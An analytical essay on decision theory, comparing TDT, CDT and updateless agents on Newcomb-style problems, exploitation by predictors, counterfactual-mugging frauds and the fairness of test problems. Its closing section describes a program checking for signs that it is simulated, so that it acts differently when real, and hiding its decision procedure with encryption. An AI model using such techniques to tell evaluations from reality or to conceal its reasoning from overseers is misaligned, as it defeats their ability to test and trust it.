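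In Problem 2, there are ten boxes, numbered from 1 to 10, and an agent may take only one. Omega has run many simulations of a TDT agent in this situation and put $1,000,000 in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega used the one with the lowest number. A TDT agent's chance of winning is therefore its chance of taking its least likely box, which can't be more than 10% because there are ten boxes. The agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability. Omega then puts the money in box 1, and the agent wins $100,000 on average. A TDT agent that can't choose at random would always take the same box and never win.

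Any other agent can follow this reasoning, take box 1 and win the million for certain. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance of winning would fall to 0.1%, while the others would still win every time.

In these two problems, Omega gives money away and nobody takes anything from the TDT agent, but a thief could use the same kind of prediction. The 2012 discussion also covered a game in which Omega simulates the visitor and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulation didn't choose. One participant compared that game to a burglar guessing the combination of a safe. If the owner chose a four-digit combination by a rule the burglar can run, he will open the safe on his first try, whereas he would have a 1 in 10,000 chance if she had chosen it at random.

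Omega could set up Problem 2 against any theory it chose to simulate, so it is doubtful that such problems test TDT fairly. But an agent that expected to meet such an Omega would still have to decide what to do about it.

### Would a TDT agent want to become a CDT agent?

CDT agents do better than TDT agents in both problems, so we might expect a TDT agent that foresaw these problems to rewrite itself. Whether it should do so depends on what the simulated copy can do.

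Suppose the agent can rewrite itself after hearing the offer in Problem 1, and Omega's simulation includes this ability. The simulated agent hears the same offer and runs the same computation, so it makes the same decision about rewriting. If the real agent became a CDT agent, the simulated agent would too, and the simulated agent would take both boxes. Omega would leave B empty, and the real agent would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. A TDT agent therefore does not rewrite itself.

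But Omega might always simulate a standard TDT program that has no chance to rewrite itself. In that case, an agent that learns of the problem in advance can become a CDT agent without changing what the simulated agent does. Box B will be full, and the agent will leave with $1,001,000. TDT itself recommends this change, because the decision to rewrite is the output of a computation that Omega didn't run.

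Even so, becoming a full CDT agent would be a bad choice for an agent that also expected to face Newcomb's problem. With a 99% accurate predictor, CDT agents average $979,000 less there than TDT agents. Switching to CDT gains only $1,000 per game in the original version of Problem 1, so the agent would gain overall only if it expected more than 979 such games for each Newcomb problem. In Problem 2 switching gains $900,000 on average, so slightly more than one game for each Newcomb problem would be enough. The agent could do better by adding an exception for cases in which Omega has simulated the standard program and remaining a TDT agent everywhere else.

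Another participant thought the important question was which problems agents will actually face. People know little about this now and may know more later, so this participant wanted them to keep reasoning about decision theory rather than fix a formal theory for all their future decisions. This is a good argument against committing early on little evidence. But it doesn't help against an Omega that simulates an agent along with its ability to reconsider, because the simulated copy has already made any revision the agent makes on hearing the offer.

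### A loss that the agent could have declined

In Newcomb's problem, CDT agents get less than one-boxers but still leave with at least $1,000. Charging them to play wouldn't make a CDT agent that expected box B to be empty lose money, because it would refuse to pay more than $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which the agent gives up money it could have kept.

In the *Adversarial Offer*, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer can buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected it not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows this. The buyer has no random device, such as a coin, whose result the seller can't predict.

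Whichever box the buyer takes, the seller probably predicted this choice and left that box empty. The box has a 25% chance of holding $3, so buying it for $1 is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, while buying nothing is worth zero.

A CDT agent nevertheless buys a box. The seller has already made her forecast, so the agent uses the same probabilities for the boxes' contents whichever action it considers. Let p₁ be its probability that she expected it to buy B1, and p₂ its probability that she expected it to buy B2. Each box holds money unless she expected the agent to buy it, so B1 is full with probability 1 − p₁ and B2 with probability 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, at least one of them is 1/2 or less, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. The agent values buying that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more.

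Once it has paid, it regrets the purchase. It now knows which box it chose, and can infer that the box is probably empty and worth $0.75 on average. It can foresee this regret, but one of the boxes always looks better than buying nothing. If it notices that it is about to buy B1, it will suspect that the seller expected this, and B2 will look better. If it then leans towards B2, B1 will look better again.

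An updateless agent declines. It treats the seller's forecast as depending on which policy it follows, so it values buying B1 at −$0.25, buying B2 at −$0.25 and buying nothing at zero. Updatelessness in the strict sense makes no difference here, because the buyer observes nothing before choosing and so has nothing to update on. An ordinary EDT agent declines as well. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider an agent that chooses whole policies by their causal effects. It still buys a box, because no policy it chooses now can causally affect yesterday's forecast.

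A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20, and the buyer cannot commit in advance to what it will do on Tuesday. A CDT agent treats its Tuesday choice as an uncertain fact about the world. It predicts that it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays $0.20 to avoid the sale. It would have lost nothing if it had refused both the cancellation and the boxes.

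A *Dutch book* is a set of deals that guarantees a loss. The guarantee matters here because causal and evidential theorists calculate expectations differently. A causal theorist may dispute the expected value of −$0.25, but not that the buyer ends up $0.20 poorer. Oesterheld and Conitzer trace the fault to Tuesday's choice. Even an EDT agent would pay on Monday if it knew that it would follow CDT the next day.

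### How defenders of CDT can reply

The buyer could have kept its dollar, but it expected to do better by buying. Joyce answered the charge that two-boxers end up poor by arguing that they never had the chance to be rich, but that defense doesn't apply to the buyer.

The scheme works even if the seller can predict a CDT agent only slightly better than chance. The agent will buy whenever the prize is above $2, because it thinks one of the boxes has at least an even chance of being full. If the seller is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10. The agent then expects to gain at least $0.05 from its purchase, but it actually loses an average of $0.055 (0.45 × $2.10 − $1). For any accuracy above 50%, some prize above $2 will make the agent buy at an average loss. People are also predictable enough to be at risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors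 against human visitors. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. Anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly by running it.

If the buyer chose between the boxes by tossing a coin the seller couldn't predict, it would find $3 half the time and make $0.50 on average, so a sensible seller wouldn't make the offer. But CDT never requires an agent to toss the coin. At most it makes the agent indifferent between tossing and choosing, and an agent that settles ties alphabetically would remain predictable. The seller can also remove the money from both boxes if she sees the buyer take out a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a CDT agent would choose a box without tossing the coin, as before.

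Another defence is that changes of mind like the one between Monday and Tuesday occur in other problems too. A CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing before a predictor examines it but not afterwards, and an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would do so before it looks inside but not afterwards. But those changes can be explained, because in between the CDT agent loses its influence over the forecast and the EDT agent learns what the boxes contain. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her forecast on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing new. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that philosophers don't yet agree on what problems with several decision points prove, but the simpler offer has only one decision point.

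Some philosophers would rather repair CDT than defend its advice. One repair lets the agent choose an option only if that option still looks best once the agent knows it will choose it. No option in the Adversarial Offer passes this test. If the buyer knows it will take B1, B2 looks better, and vice versa. If it knows it will decline, it expects both boxes to be full and wants to buy one.

Another repair is to have the agent follow the policy it would have bound itself to before its first decision. Such an agent refuses to pay the $0.20 on Monday, because a plan of buying nothing costs less. But this rule makes the agent's choices depend on trivial facts about its past. Suppose that on Thursday it decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans it, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. It then takes one box, because its plan dates from before the scan. If it hadn't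 faced the peppermint decision, its first decision would have come after the scan, and it would have taken both boxes.

The most promising repair is to let the agent hold several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set least favourable to that option. B1 is probably empty under one set and B2 under another, so the agent declines to buy either. In Newcomb's problem it still takes both boxes, because under every set the two together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. However, an agent this pessimistic will also refuse some offers that would have benefited it.

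Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. This seems right for an agent whose program a seller can run. A defender can say that CDT was never meant for such situations, but then the designer of a predictable agent will want a different theory. If it heard about the seller before Sunday, even a CDT agent would edit its program to decline, just as it would edit its program to one-box.

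### Paying on a false claim

Updateless agents avoid the seller's trap but can be tricked in another way. Nesov's puzzle depends on his stipulation that Omega is honest. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader posted as Omega, announcing that the coin had landed the wrong way and that everybody now owed $100. Another reader replied that they didn't believe it.

To see how much trust the argument needs, keep the version in which Omega asks for $100 on heads and pays $1,000 on tails. Suppose that the agent's prior gives probability q to meeting an honest Omega and 1 − q to meeting a fraud, who tosses no coin, always asks for $100 and never pays anybody. A policy of paying brings an average of $450 with the honest Omega and loses $100 with the fraud. Its value in dollars is

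450q − 100(1 − q) = 550q − 100,

and refusing is worth zero. Paying is therefore best only if q is above 100/550, or about 18%.

The updateless agent will pay even when the person asking is very probably a fraud. A fraud always asks for money, whereas an honest Omega asks only half the time. The agent breaks even when one in ten of those who ask is honest, because every honest request has an equally likely counterpart in which Omega pays out $1,000, ten times what the agent gives to each person who asks.

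A fraud can promise a larger prize without spending anything, and larger promises need less trust.

| Prize claimed | Lowest prior probability of honesty at which paying breaks even | Share of those asking who are then honest |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 18.2% | 10% |
| $10,000 | 2.0% | 1% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The second row uses Nesov's original prize. An agent is safe from this escalation only if, under its prior, the probability that a claim is honest falls at least as fast as the size of the claim grows. Some readers of Nesov's post reasoned roughly this way. When one of them raised the stakes until Omega was asking for fifteen murders, another replied that anyone who seemed to hear such a request was more likely to have gone insane.

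Nesov pointed out in the comments that an agent can adopt a policy of paying only in the situation he described, rather than giving $100 to whoever asks. The policy can also include a test. If an honest Omega always passes the test and a fraud passes one time in ten, an agent that pays only those who pass gets an average of 450q − 10(1 − q) dollars, where q is the probability that the one asking is honest. The test lowers the value of q needed to break even from 18% to about 2%.

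An updateless agent should also consider who a reputation for paying would attract. Each honest Omega is worth $450 to it on average and each fraud costs it $100, so it can afford four frauds for every honest Omega but not five. If its reputation would attract five, the agent should refuse from the start. It can account for this because it evaluates whole policies, but its prior has to be accurate about the number of frauds.

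The agent may also have to consider No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives 30% to an honest Omega, a probability n to No-mega, and the rest to frauds. If No-mega pays $1,000, the policy of paying Omega is worth 65 + 100n dollars and the policy of refusing is worth 1,000n dollars, so refusing is better if n is above roughly 7%. Without frauds, n would have to be above roughly 31%. Suspicion of fraud therefore means that a much smaller probability of No-mega can reverse the agent's choice.

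An updateless agent that meets Omega still counts what No-mega would have paid. There is some reason to think No-mega less likely from the start, because any description of it must include a description of Omega, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses will give it less weight. A reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* argues more generally that thought experiments usually specify the prior, whereas a real agent would have a broad one and would pay only because it judged the mugger more likely to exist than an anti-mugger.

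### Aiming at the prior

A fraud who can read an agent's program can also read its prior and choose the story to which the prior gives the most weight. Suppose the prior gives 30% to an honest Omega and 70% to a fraud, and the agent calculates that paying is worth $65 on average. If a fraud who has seen these numbers shows up and asks, the agent hands over $100 with no chance of getting anything back. The calculation was correct for the agent's prior, but the fraud chose to appear because of that prior, and the 30% figure doesn't reflect this.

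At first sight the damage seems limited to $100, because the agent would refuse to pay if the same fraud came back and claimed to have tossed the coin again. By the prior, an honest Omega would have had only an even chance of asking the first time. Paying a second time is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.5 × $450 = $67.50 to the agent in the honest case and costs it 0.7 × $100 = $70 in the fraudulent case.

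The fraud can get around this with a better story. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) discusses an Omega that returns repeatedly with the result of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, an honest Omega of this type would ask for money every week, so the agent can't learn whether it is honest from never being paid. If the prior gives this story 30% too, the honest case adds $135 a week to the expected value of paying and the other case subtracts $70, and these figures never change. A fraud who tells this story collects $5,200 a year for as long as the agent has money. An updateful agent would refuse in the first week, but it would also refuse an honest Omega.

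A strange prior can cause trouble even without an adversary. Demski gives the example of "lizard worlds", in which lizards reward agents for behaving in an updateful way. An updateless agent whose prior gives these worlds enough weight may act to please the lizards even in a world where they don't exist. One commenter objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since someone with a high prior probability for a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples might never eat one. Demski agrees that the cases are related but thinks the updateless agent is worse off, because it still values what the lizards would have given it, whereas an updateful agent can stop caring about them once it finds itself in a world without lizards.

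Another commenter replied that for every lizard that rewards a behaviour, another may punish it. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out. Even if the strange possibilities in a prior roughly cancel out, an adversary who has studied the prior could look for the places where they don't.

### Must advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Some writers on AI, including Stephen Omohundro in 2008, have suggested that competition will remove exploitable preferences from advanced systems, which will therefore act as if they were maximising expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales disputes this. According to Riley Harris's summary for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Bales uses "exploitation" in a narrow sense, in which an agent is exploitable if someone can offer it a series of choices that leads to a guaranteed loss. For example, an agent that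 pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange, and another $1 to swap back, ends up with the same apple and $2 less.

Bales begins with organisations that survive in competitive markets despite being exploitable in this sense. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If three directors rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The board could therefore pay for a series of switches and end up with the plan it started with. Either this rarely costs companies much in practice, or voting has advantages that make up for it.

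He then argues that protection against exploitation is worth less than it seems. An agent gains nothing by guarding against trades that nobody will ever offer. To exploit an agent, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to supply the goods. Even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can lose money to a liar or to a trader who knows more about the stock market.

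Protection also has drawbacks. Making all of an agent's choices consistent takes more computation than any real system could do, unless the agent describes the world very coarsely. The same effort might be better spent on making the system good at finance or at detecting lies. An inconsistent system might even have a reason not to want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences, and might spend resources on getting A instead of C when its maker would have preferred C.

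Bales concludes that competition will probably push AI systems towards avoiding exploitation, mainly in the situations where they are most likely to face it, but won't make them immune. This seems reasonable, although the comparison with company boards may be too reassuring. If a program's code leaked, outsiders could run a copy to find out what it would choose, whereas they can't run a copy of a board to find out how it will vote and seldom know its preferences in detail.

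Consistent preferences are not enough to protect an agent from an adversary who can predict its choices. A CDT agent that pays $0.20 to avoid the sale of boxes is maximising expected utility, as CDT calculates it, on both Monday and Tuesday. Its only preference is for more money over less. The seller profits from the way the agent reasons about her prediction, and she needs only a copy of its program and $3 to put in a box.

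## Fair tests, and whether any procedure can be best on all of them

A TDT agent's losses in Problems 1 and 2 count against TDT only if those problems are fair tests. Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if doing worse on it than other agents reflects badly on an agent's rationality. Doing worse by chance doesn't, since a lottery winner ends up richer than people who didn't buy a ticket, even though buying one was foolish. He therefore requires that the agent do worse systematically and foresee that it will.

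Even an agent that meets both conditions may have chosen well. In the smoking lesion problem, a smoker with the lesion knows that she will probably fare worse than a non-smoker without it, but abstaining wouldn't improve her health. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a similar case about a gene and chewing gum.

### The rule behind the payoffs

Yudkowsky considers a problem fair, or "decision-determined", if the rule for what each agent receives uses no facts about the agent except what it chooses, or would choose, in the decisions it faces in that problem. The rule may also involve chance. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time. The rule uses the agent's choice once to fill box B and once to pay out, and does not depend on the agent's age, genes or program.

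Past results can't establish that a problem is fair. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a day and people with another ill for a month. If only people with the second genotype have ever taken B, then everyone who made the same choice has had the same result. But B's effect still depends on genotype, and someone with the first genotype who knew this would be foolish to take A.

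A problem that pays agents according to the theory they use is clearly unfair. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor that hates followers of some theory Q and leaves box B empty for them, whatever they would choose, but fills it for everyone else. All agents then do best to take both boxes. Q-agents get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000, but this difference is not evidence of how well Q-agents choose. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem is also unfair, because in a footnote he has the predictor leave B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin. A person who takes only B because of a coin toss gets nothing, while one who reasons her way to the same choice gets $1,000,000.

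Causal theorists may prefer a narrower standard, under which a problem is fair only if its payoffs depend solely on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky agrees that no agent can beat a CDT agent on problems that meet this standard. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet it, because the predictor acts before the agent does.

Yudkowsky defends the wider standard with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man stranded in the desert promises a passing driver $100 for a ride home, where the money is. The rescue would cost the driver $20 in food and petrol. The driver is selfish and a good judge of character, and the man can't lie convincingly. The driver gains $80 from a man who will pay and loses $20 on one who won't, so he helps only people he thinks are more than 20% likely to pay. He has no wish to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky argues that a decision theory should cover such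 cases because people do treat others according to how they expect them to behave.

He adds that the forecast needn't be good. If being a one-boxer raised the chance of a full box by only 0.0001, that would be worth $100 in Newcomb's problem. This is too little to justify leaving $1,000 behind, but CDT's calculation would still be slightly wrong, and the error could matter to an agent deciding how to divide its money.

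### A fair problem that singles out one procedure

The driver predicts what the man in front of him will do, whereas Omega in Problem 1 simulates a TDT agent, whoever the visitor is. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the 2012 post that introduced both problems, presents them as fair because the payoff depends on which boxes the visitor takes and on what the simulated agent did, which is the same for every visitor. Omega never asks which theory the visitor follows. The post contrasts this with Discrimination, an openly unfair problem in which Omega leaves B empty if it detects that the visitor is running TDT.

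Problem 1 therefore meets the letter of Yudkowsky's definition. Yet by a TDT agent's own reckoning, its options differ from everyone else's.

| Visitor | Takes only B | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Any other agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

One commenter argued that the difference arises because a TDT visitor, unlike every other visitor, can't tell that it isn't the simulated agent. It lacks this knowledge because of the program it runs, not because of anything it decides.

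A very small difference between programs may change this. Another commenter imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a line of text that names the program and doesn't affect how it runs. Omega announces that it simulated Alice. Alice has to take only B, because the simulated program is exactly like her and faces the same offer. Bob can see that the simulated program has a different name, so he can take both boxes without changing what the simulated Alice does, and he gets $1,001,000. If Alice and Bob played the prisoner's dilemma against each other, each would face a near-copy in the same position, so they could still cooperate. But Omega can build another problem around Bob, or say only that it simulated some TDT agent, in which case neither program can tell itself apart from the simulated one.

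The obvious fix, which one commenter proposed, is to call a problem unfair if Omega simulates a particular theory instead of the visitor. But the same commenter noted that a long computation may amount to simulating TDT even if nobody has labelled it that way, and that there may be no general way to find out.

### Why every procedure has such a problem

A further comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT* extended Problem 2 to any procedure, which we can call X. There are ten boxes, the visitor may take one, and the argument runs as follows:

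1. Omega works out how likely X is to take each box. The ten probabilities add up to 100%, so the smallest is at most 10%.
2. Omega puts the prize in the box that X is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if several tie. Call this box k. It is the same box for every visitor.
3. An agent running X takes box k at most 10% of the time, so it wins at most 10% of the time.
4. A program that simply takes box k wins every time.
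5. Everyone who takes box k gets the prize and everyone else gets nothing, so the problem is fair by Yudkowsky's definition.

The winning program in step 4 needs no intelligence. A more general agent could find k by simulating X, as Omega did. The proof assumes that X eventually makes a choice. A CDT agent may never make one in the problem built around CDT, because it would have to work out what a simulated copy of itself concludes about a further simulated copy, and so on. Omega would then need an extra rule for programs that never finish.

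Several participants compared this with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel proved that if a computer could list a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, those axioms leave some truth unproved. Adding that truth as an axiom produces a new system that leaves another truth unproved. Similarly, a designer can give X an exception for the problem built around X, but another problem can then be built around the new procedure. One participant therefore doubted that a better definition of fairness would help. Excluding all such problems would be like claiming that arithmetic is complete except for sentences like Gödel's, when nobody has said exactly which sentences those are.

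So no procedure does best on every fair problem, but this doesn't mean that all procedures are equally good. The program that always takes box k beats X here but would be useless on almost any other problem.

### How far randomising helps

In a simpler game, Omega simulates X once and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes X didn't take. Choosing at random fully solves this game. As long as the simulation draws its own random numbers, an agent running X wins half the time, and no other agent can do better.

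In the ten-box problem, Omega uses X's probabilities instead of the result of a single run, so randomising helps X no more than it helped TDT in Problem 2. X wins 10% of the time, and any other agent can still find the prize in box 1.

One commenter suggested that Omega should have to estimate the probabilities by running X many times. The box that X took least often would then vary by luck, and nobody could know in advance where the prize was. Others replied that Omega could read the probabilities from X's program, or could treat counts as tied if they differed by no more than chance would explain. Under the tie rule, X might favour box 1 by too little for Omega to notice, and win slightly more than 10% of the time. An agent also needs precise information about X to beat it, because the prize would move from box 1 to box 7 if X took box 7 with a probability just below 10% and each of the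 others with a probability just above it.

Problem 1 involves no tie-breaking, and randomising doesn't help there at all. Suppose a TDT agent takes only B with probability r and otherwise takes both boxes. The simulated agent does the same, so B is full with probability r. The average payoffs in dollars are:

- TDT agent: 1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r)
- CDT agent: 1,000,000r + 1,000

The CDT agent is ahead by 1,000r dollars. A TDT agent can close the gap only by always taking both boxes. Both agents would then get $1,000, and the TDT agent would give up $999,000 to avoid being $1,000 behind.

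### The same result in provability logic

Fallenstein, Soares's co-author, later turned the argument into a theorem in provability logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, researchers use this logic to study what a theory of arithmetic can express about its own proofs. It is useful here because an agent can use proofs to reason about a world that contains a copy of itself. If the agent instead tried to run the whole world as a program, that program would run the agent, which would run the world again, without end.

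In this setting, a decision theory takes a description of the world and selects one of a finite list of actions, using only what it can prove about that world. A problem is fair if the logic proves that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. Fallenstein's "evil" problem for a theory T gives the second-best outcome to any agent that takes the action T would take in that same problem, and the best outcome to any agent that takes a different one. The definition is circular, because the problem and T's action depend on each other, but a fixed-point theorem guarantees that T still has exactly one answer. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a simple rival that takes another action gets the best. This result applies to every decision theory of this form, as long as there are at least two actions and two outcomes. These theories don't use random numbers, so the ten-box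 argument is still needed for agents that do.

Fallenstein also proved a more encouraging result about *modal UDT*, a version of UDT by Vladimir Slepnev. A modal UDT agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove would lead to the outcome it is considering. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action. Its proofs start from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Fallenstein showed that for every fair problem of this kind, there is a finite list of true axioms that can be added to Peano arithmetic so that modal UDT chooses optimally.

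The proof relies on each action in a fair problem having one fixed outcome, which the extra axioms can state. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best available outcome. A proof that a different action leads to something better can't mislead it. All its axioms are true, so everything it proves is true, and if it took that action it would get something better than the best available outcome, which is impossible.

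This is a weak kind of optimality. For each fair problem, some version of modal UDT does best, but no version does best on all of them, because a version with extra axioms is a new theory with its own evil problem. Whoever supplies the table of actions and outcomes has also already solved the problem for the agent. A later refinement replaces the table with a sufficiently strong assumption that arithmetic is consistent. This reveals less of the solution, but how strong the assumption must be still depends on the problem. The agent must also recognise when no proof exists, which no real computer can always do.

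Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can outperform Gloria on decision-determined problems depends on a similar assumption, that she knows the true payoff of every choice. Suppose Omega builds Problem 1 around Gloria herself. She knows that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty, so she takes both. The simulated Gloria did the same, so B is empty and she gets $1,000. Nobody outperforms her, since B is empty for every visitor. In the version built around TDT, the TDT agent gets $1,000,000 and every two-boxer outperforms it. An agent can therefore be unbeaten on its own version of a problem and still earn far less than another agent that is beaten on its own version.

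### Tests that name no theory in particular

If the trouble with Problem 1 is that Omega always simulates TDT, choosing the simulated agent with a fair coin should remove it. Suppose Omega simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, and presents this same offer to whichever agent it simulates. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent took only B, and box A holds $1,000 as before.

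A CDT agent that is sure it isn't the simulation takes both boxes, because their contents are already fixed. A TDT agent takes only B, because its choice determines whether B is full on tails. Box B is therefore full half the time, so the TDT agent expects $500,000 and the CDT agent expects $501,000. (A comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives the CDT agent's figure as $500,500, an arithmetic slip.) The TDT agent would do worse by taking both boxes, since B would then always be empty and it would get only $1,000.

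The result looks different when we consider what each theory loses by its choice. The table shows the average payoff to one of the two theories for each combination of their choices.

| This theory's choice | Other theory takes only B | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Taking only B brings an agent $499,000 more, whatever the other theory's agents do. By taking both, CDT agents cost themselves $499,000 each and cost TDT agents $500,000 each. They finish $1,000 ahead because they lose slightly less. One commenter called their choice a mistake that happens to cost them less than it costs TDT agents. A causal theorist would deny that it is a mistake, for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem, but could hardly claim that CDT agents finish ahead by choosing well.

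A later version doesn't mention any theory. Omega picks a program at random from a population and simulates it. Let s be the share of programs whose choice is tied to the TDT agent's, and suppose that all the others take both boxes. The TDT agent gets an average of 1,000,000s dollars by taking only B and $1,000 by taking both, so it takes only B if s is above 0.1%. A CDT agent then averages 1,000,000s + 1,000 dollars, which is $1,000 more than the TDT agent gets. But if the TDT agents also took both boxes, everyone would get only $1,000.

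### Two TDT agents and one CDT agent

CDT agents can also do better than TDT agents without any Omega. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* saw a resemblance to a puzzle of Wei Dai's about two TDT agents and one CDT agent. In a simple version, two of the three, chosen at random, play the prisoner's dilemma once, and neither can tell which theory the other follows. The payoffs can be the same as for the psychological twins, with $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector.

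A TDT agent that has to play is equally likely to face the other TDT agent or the CDT agent. If TDT agents cooperate, it expects 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000. If they defect, it gets $1,000, so it cooperates. The CDT agent defects and always faces a TDT agent, so it gets $1,001,000 every time it plays.

This is about twice what a TDT agent expects, but the CDT agent can expect it only if the TDT agents can't recognise it. If they could, they would defect against it and it would get only $1,000. It also needs other agents to cooperate. In a large population where a share t of agents follow TDT, a TDT agent averages 1,000,000t dollars and a CDT agent averages $1,000 more. If agents copied whoever was earning most, CDT would spread, t would fall, and almost everyone would end up with about $1,000.

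In the 2012 post, the writer considered what program a person should submit to play against TDT agents. His best guess was a simple program that always defects. But he saw that if the TDT agents could inspect the program first, they might threaten to defect against anything that would defect against them. It would then be unclear whose decision came first, and he admitted he was confused.

### What such losses count for

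One response is that these losses don't show that one procedure is worse than another, because a problem can be built to make any procedure lose. A commenter distinguished between winning as much as one can and winning more than anyone else. If Omega gave every CDT agent a billion dollars for turning up to Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent should still take one box and leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. By the first standard, the TDT agent in Problem 1 does as well as it can, whereas the CDT agent in Newcomb's problem could have won more by taking one box.

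A causal theorist will dispute what each agent could have won. In her view, the CDT agent in Newcomb's problem took all the money there was, because box B was already empty when it chose. The TDT agent in Problem 1 chose when box B was already full, and left $1,000 behind in the other box. The standard of winning as much as one can therefore favours TDT only if we already accept TDT's view of what would have happened otherwise. *Problematic Problems for TDT* acknowledges that it is awkward for a TDT supporter to complain that Omega rewards irrationality, because causal theorists say the same about Newcomb's predictor.

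The argument that every procedure has such a problem doesn't share this weakness, because it makes no assumption about which theory is right. But it justifies dismissing a loss only when the problem was built around the losing program. Dai's puzzle isn't built around TDT, whose followers earn less because they can't tell whom they are playing against. A designer who expected a program to meet many disguised defectors couldn't dismiss that loss as an artefact of the test.

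The other response is to consider which problems an agent will meet. The post ends with the question of whether beings like Omega are more likely to offer Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, where TDT does well, or problems like those in the post. Commenters gave realistic examples of the first kind. A shopkeeper lets a customer take goods and pay tomorrow only if the customer's face suggests he will come back. A trading program may share the market with thousands of near-identical copies, and will do worse if it fails to predict their actions from its own. An AI may have to negotiate with people who can read its source code. One sceptic thought Newcomb's problem too artificial to guide the design of such systems. Someone replied that an artificial case can expose a flaw that would be hard to find in everyday ones.

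The trading program can face both kinds of problem in the same market. If all the copies pick the same undervalued share, they push up its price, and the profit goes to a program that bought something else. One commenter described Problems 1 and 2 as the reverse of the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent gains by acting differently from its opponent and so does badly against itself. Nobody in the discussion had figures on which kind is more common.

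The answer may also change with the procedure that designers choose, because nobody has a reason to set a trap for a program that hardly anyone runs. In one version of the ten-box problem, Omega simulates agents in proportion to how common they are likely to be in the future, so the most popular procedure is the most likely to miss the prize. A thief would also target common procedures. A procedure may do well for years while it is rare, then start to lose money once enough agents use it to make it worth studying.

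## Checking one's own hardware and telling oneself from a simulation

A widely used program would be harder to trap if each machine running it could tell a real offer from a predictor's simulation of one. In Problem 1, where Omega fills box B only if a simulated TDT agent took B alone, a real TDT agent leaves $1,000 behind because the simulated agent's choice must match its own. During the 2012 discussion, a commenter suggested a two-line program that takes only B if it is in a simulation and both boxes otherwise. If the program could always tell whether it was in a simulation, the simulated agent would take only B, Omega would fill B, and the real agent would leave with $1,001,000, as much as any CDT agent.

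TDT allows this. The two agents still run the same computation, but a computation can give different outputs for different inputs. The plan works only if the real agent has some input that the simulated one lacks.

### Looking for signs of a simulation

Stray radiation occasionally flips a bit in a computer's memory, so the commenter suggested that an agent could compare the current rate of such errors with the average in its records. It could also check the stars, planets and satellites against what it knows of the sky, at as many wavelengths as possible. The commenter thought people had some practice at this, since dreamers often realise they are dreaming when they start testing their surroundings.

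*Problematic Problems for TDT* replies that Omega, by assumption, has enough computing power to simulate nearly anything, including a sky that matches the agent's memories. The agent might even have spent its whole life in the simulation. Omega also usually makes the offer in a sealed room, so it may not have to simulate much. Omega may not know which bits of the agent's memory radiation will flip, but it can add random errors at the usual rate.

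Omega tells each visitor that it ran a simulation before the visitor came in. If Omega always tells the truth and says this to the simulated agent too, there must have been an earlier simulation, and another before that, without end. One commenter therefore suggested that Omega should say that either it has already run a simulation or the visitor is in one. This is true for both agents, so neither can use it to tell whether it is the simulated one.

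The commenter who proposed the checks also worried that Omega might tamper with the simulated agent's test. To prevent this, the agent could run its decision procedure under fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting them. Omega then couldn't learn how the agent decides by inspecting the hardware, unless it could break the encryption.

But Omega can copy a program without understanding it. If a machine can turn the encrypted result into an act, an exact copy of the machine will do the same when given the same inputs. Encryption would stop Omega only if Omega couldn't copy some part of the machine, such as a chip that held the key. An agent that hid itself this well would also lose the benefits of being predictable.

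### When a check is worth using

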